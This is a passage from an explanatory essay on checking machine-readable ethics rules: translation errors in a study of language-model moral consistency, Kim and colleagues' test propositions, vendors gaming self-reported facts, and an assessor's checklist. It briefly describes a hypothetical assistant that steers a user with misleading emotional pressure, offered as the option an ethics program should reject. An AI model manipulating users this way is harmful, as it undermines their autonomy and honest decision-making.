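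Translation can also distort research on what language models believe. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small models four moral scenarios. In one, you tell your mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. Each scenario had three wordings for each of three moral theories. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into logic, and the researchers compared them in pairs. The counts for individual scenarios add up to 9 conflicting pairs out of 36 (25 per cent) under deontology, 7 (19 per cent) under utilitarianism and 3 (8 per cent) under virtue ethics. The overall averages printed for the last two, 22 and about 14 per cent, don't match these counts. The 78 per cent in their abstract comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted.

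At least one of these conflicts seems to come from the translation. In one answer about the mother, whether the lie is morally correct depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The translation turned "depends on" into "if and only if", and Nokhiz and colleagues counted a conflict because this made a fact equivalent to an obligation. But the two answers are compatible in English, and even the two formulas can be true together. In another example, the translation used a special predicate for "depends on", which would have avoided the problem here.

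The models may still be inconsistent, since other pairs look contradictory. A firm that asks a language model whether an advertisement is harmful should therefore phrase the question in several ways before entering the answer as a fact.

### From a situation to a predicate

Drechsler and Plump imagine an assistant that can either steer a user with misleading emotional pressure or set out the facts and leave the decision to them. Their program ranks the second option higher because the first violates autonomy and non-manipulation. But the program receives only the labels given to each option, so if somebody has labelled the emotional pressure as ordinary advice, it can apply its rules correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. Drechsler and Plump compare this with checking the design of a computer chip, where a proof about a model of the chip does not rule out mistakes in the model itself.

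An assessor can measure this problem by having two people classify the same messages separately. If they disagree about a third of the messages, a verdict that depends on `manipulates` is not very reliable until they agree on a clearer definition.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a way to separate moral questions from factual ones. They start from an "action plan", an act together with the agent's reasons for it. An ethical principle then implies a "test proposition" that must be true if the plan is ethical, and evidence settles whether it is true.

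In their main example, someone steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. The generalisation principle requires that the thief could rationally believe the following to be possible: everybody with these reasons steals, and the reasons still apply to the thief. In symbols:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

C stands for the reasons, A for the act and *a* for the agent. The arrow means that a person takes the reasons to justify the act, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". If everybody stole whenever they could get away with it, shops would install better security and the thief would be caught. The proposition is therefore false and the theft unethical. An investigator could gather evidence for this by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

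The same method works for an online shop that displays a false countdown because customers believe it. The test proposition is that customers would still believe false countdowns if every shop used them whenever customers would believe them. A researcher could check this without relying on the shop's view of its own ethics, by studying customers who often see false countdowns. If those customers have stopped believing them, this is evidence that the proposition is false.

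Public opinion can be evidence too, but it does not decide the moral question. In some places drivers expect cars to pull out from a side street without waiting for a gap, and in others pulling out this way causes accidents. Kim and colleagues would use a survey of what drivers consider acceptable to estimate the danger, then apply a utilitarian principle to that estimate.

The method still depends on the agent's account of its reasons. The shop might say that it uses false countdowns both because customers believe them and because it sells only antique clocks. Few shops sell only antique clocks, so customers might go on believing countdowns even if all of those shops used false ones. Kim and colleagues exclude details that play no part in the justification, but an assessor may find it hard to prove that selling only antique clocks played no part.

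Their principle of respect for autonomy has a different weakness, because it considers what is possible but not how likely it is. In their example, a driver with another car close behind is allowed to brake for a pedestrian because the cars might not collide, even if a collision is likely. By the same reasoning, a firm could sell a customer a battery that will probably catch fire, because it might not. To rule this out, an assessor would also need the utilitarian test and figures on how often the batteries fail.

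### Facts that the vendor supplies

A vendor that fills in its own product justification document can get a YES by leaving things out. The repaired version of Correa da Silva's program should give a NO to the vendor with aggressive marketing and no documentation. But that vendor gets a YES if it leaves hype off the list of potential harms, leaves the marketing out of the file, or records a single vague page as "documentation". Some vendors would do this deliberately, and others would just not think of the risk.

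One remedy is for the program to give no verdict until the vendor has answered a fixed list of questions, including whether its marketing is aggressive. A vendor that wants to hide something then has to lie, which is riskier than saying nothing. Someone other than the vendor also has to write the list of harms, or the vendor can still leave out hype.

Another option is to let the program answer "unknown". In these rules, `yes(marketing)` means that the marketing is aggressive and `no(manual)` means that there is no documentation. If nobody has answered a question, the file contains neither a `yes` nor a `no` for it.

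```
hype :- yes(marketing), no(manual).
no_hype :- no(marketing).
no_hype :- yes(manual).
unknown :- not hype, not no_hype.
```

Each question can be answered yes, no or not at all, which makes nine combinations. The program derives hype in one of them, rules it out in five and returns "unknown" in three. If the vendor has a manual, for example, these rules exclude hype whatever the marketing is like. "Unknown" appears only when a missing fact could change the verdict, so the assessor can see what to ask next. The firm should decide beforehand that "unknown" delays the launch, because managers facing a deadline will be tempted to treat it as approval.

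Outside evidence is the most expensive remedy. An assessor can reduce the cost by confirming only the facts that help the vendor, such as the existence of a manual, since vendors have little reason to invent facts that count against them. Outsiders can also help decide which rules and harms belong in the program. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) describes rules for research that uses people's financial data to study their mental health. The researchers identified the ethical issues through their institution's ethics review and a data protection impact assessment, and consulted the literature and the EU AI Act. Their rules cover collecting and modelling data but not deployment, so the researchers would need another source for harms that arise only when a clinic or bank uses the results.

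| What the vendor does | Required answers | "Unknown" as an answer | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the aggressive marketing | the vendor must admit it or lie | replaces the YES | an assessor can look at the advertisements |
| Claims documentation that doesn't exist | no help | no help | an assessor can ask to see it |
| Leaves hype off the list of harms | helps only if somebody else writes the list | no help | an outsider can review the list |

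Only outside evidence helps in every row. Combining it with "unknown" probably makes sense, so that the program identifies the facts that matter and the assessor spends time on those.

### A checklist

1. Before anybody writes code, have the people responsible for the standard describe test cases and give their verdicts, with a case on each side of every exception.
2. Delete each fact in turn, repeat the query, and look for rules that never apply.
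3. Add facts that should make no difference.
4. Put the derivation into plain English and show it to somebody who knows the standard.
5. If there is a proof, find out which definitions, options and beliefs it assumes.
6. Have two translators work separately, and settle every case in which their programs disagree.
7. Have two people apply each moral term to the same situations and compare their answers.
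8. Have somebody outside the firm review the list of harms and confirm the facts that favour the vendor.
9. If a missing fact could change the verdict, report "unknown" and wait for the fact.
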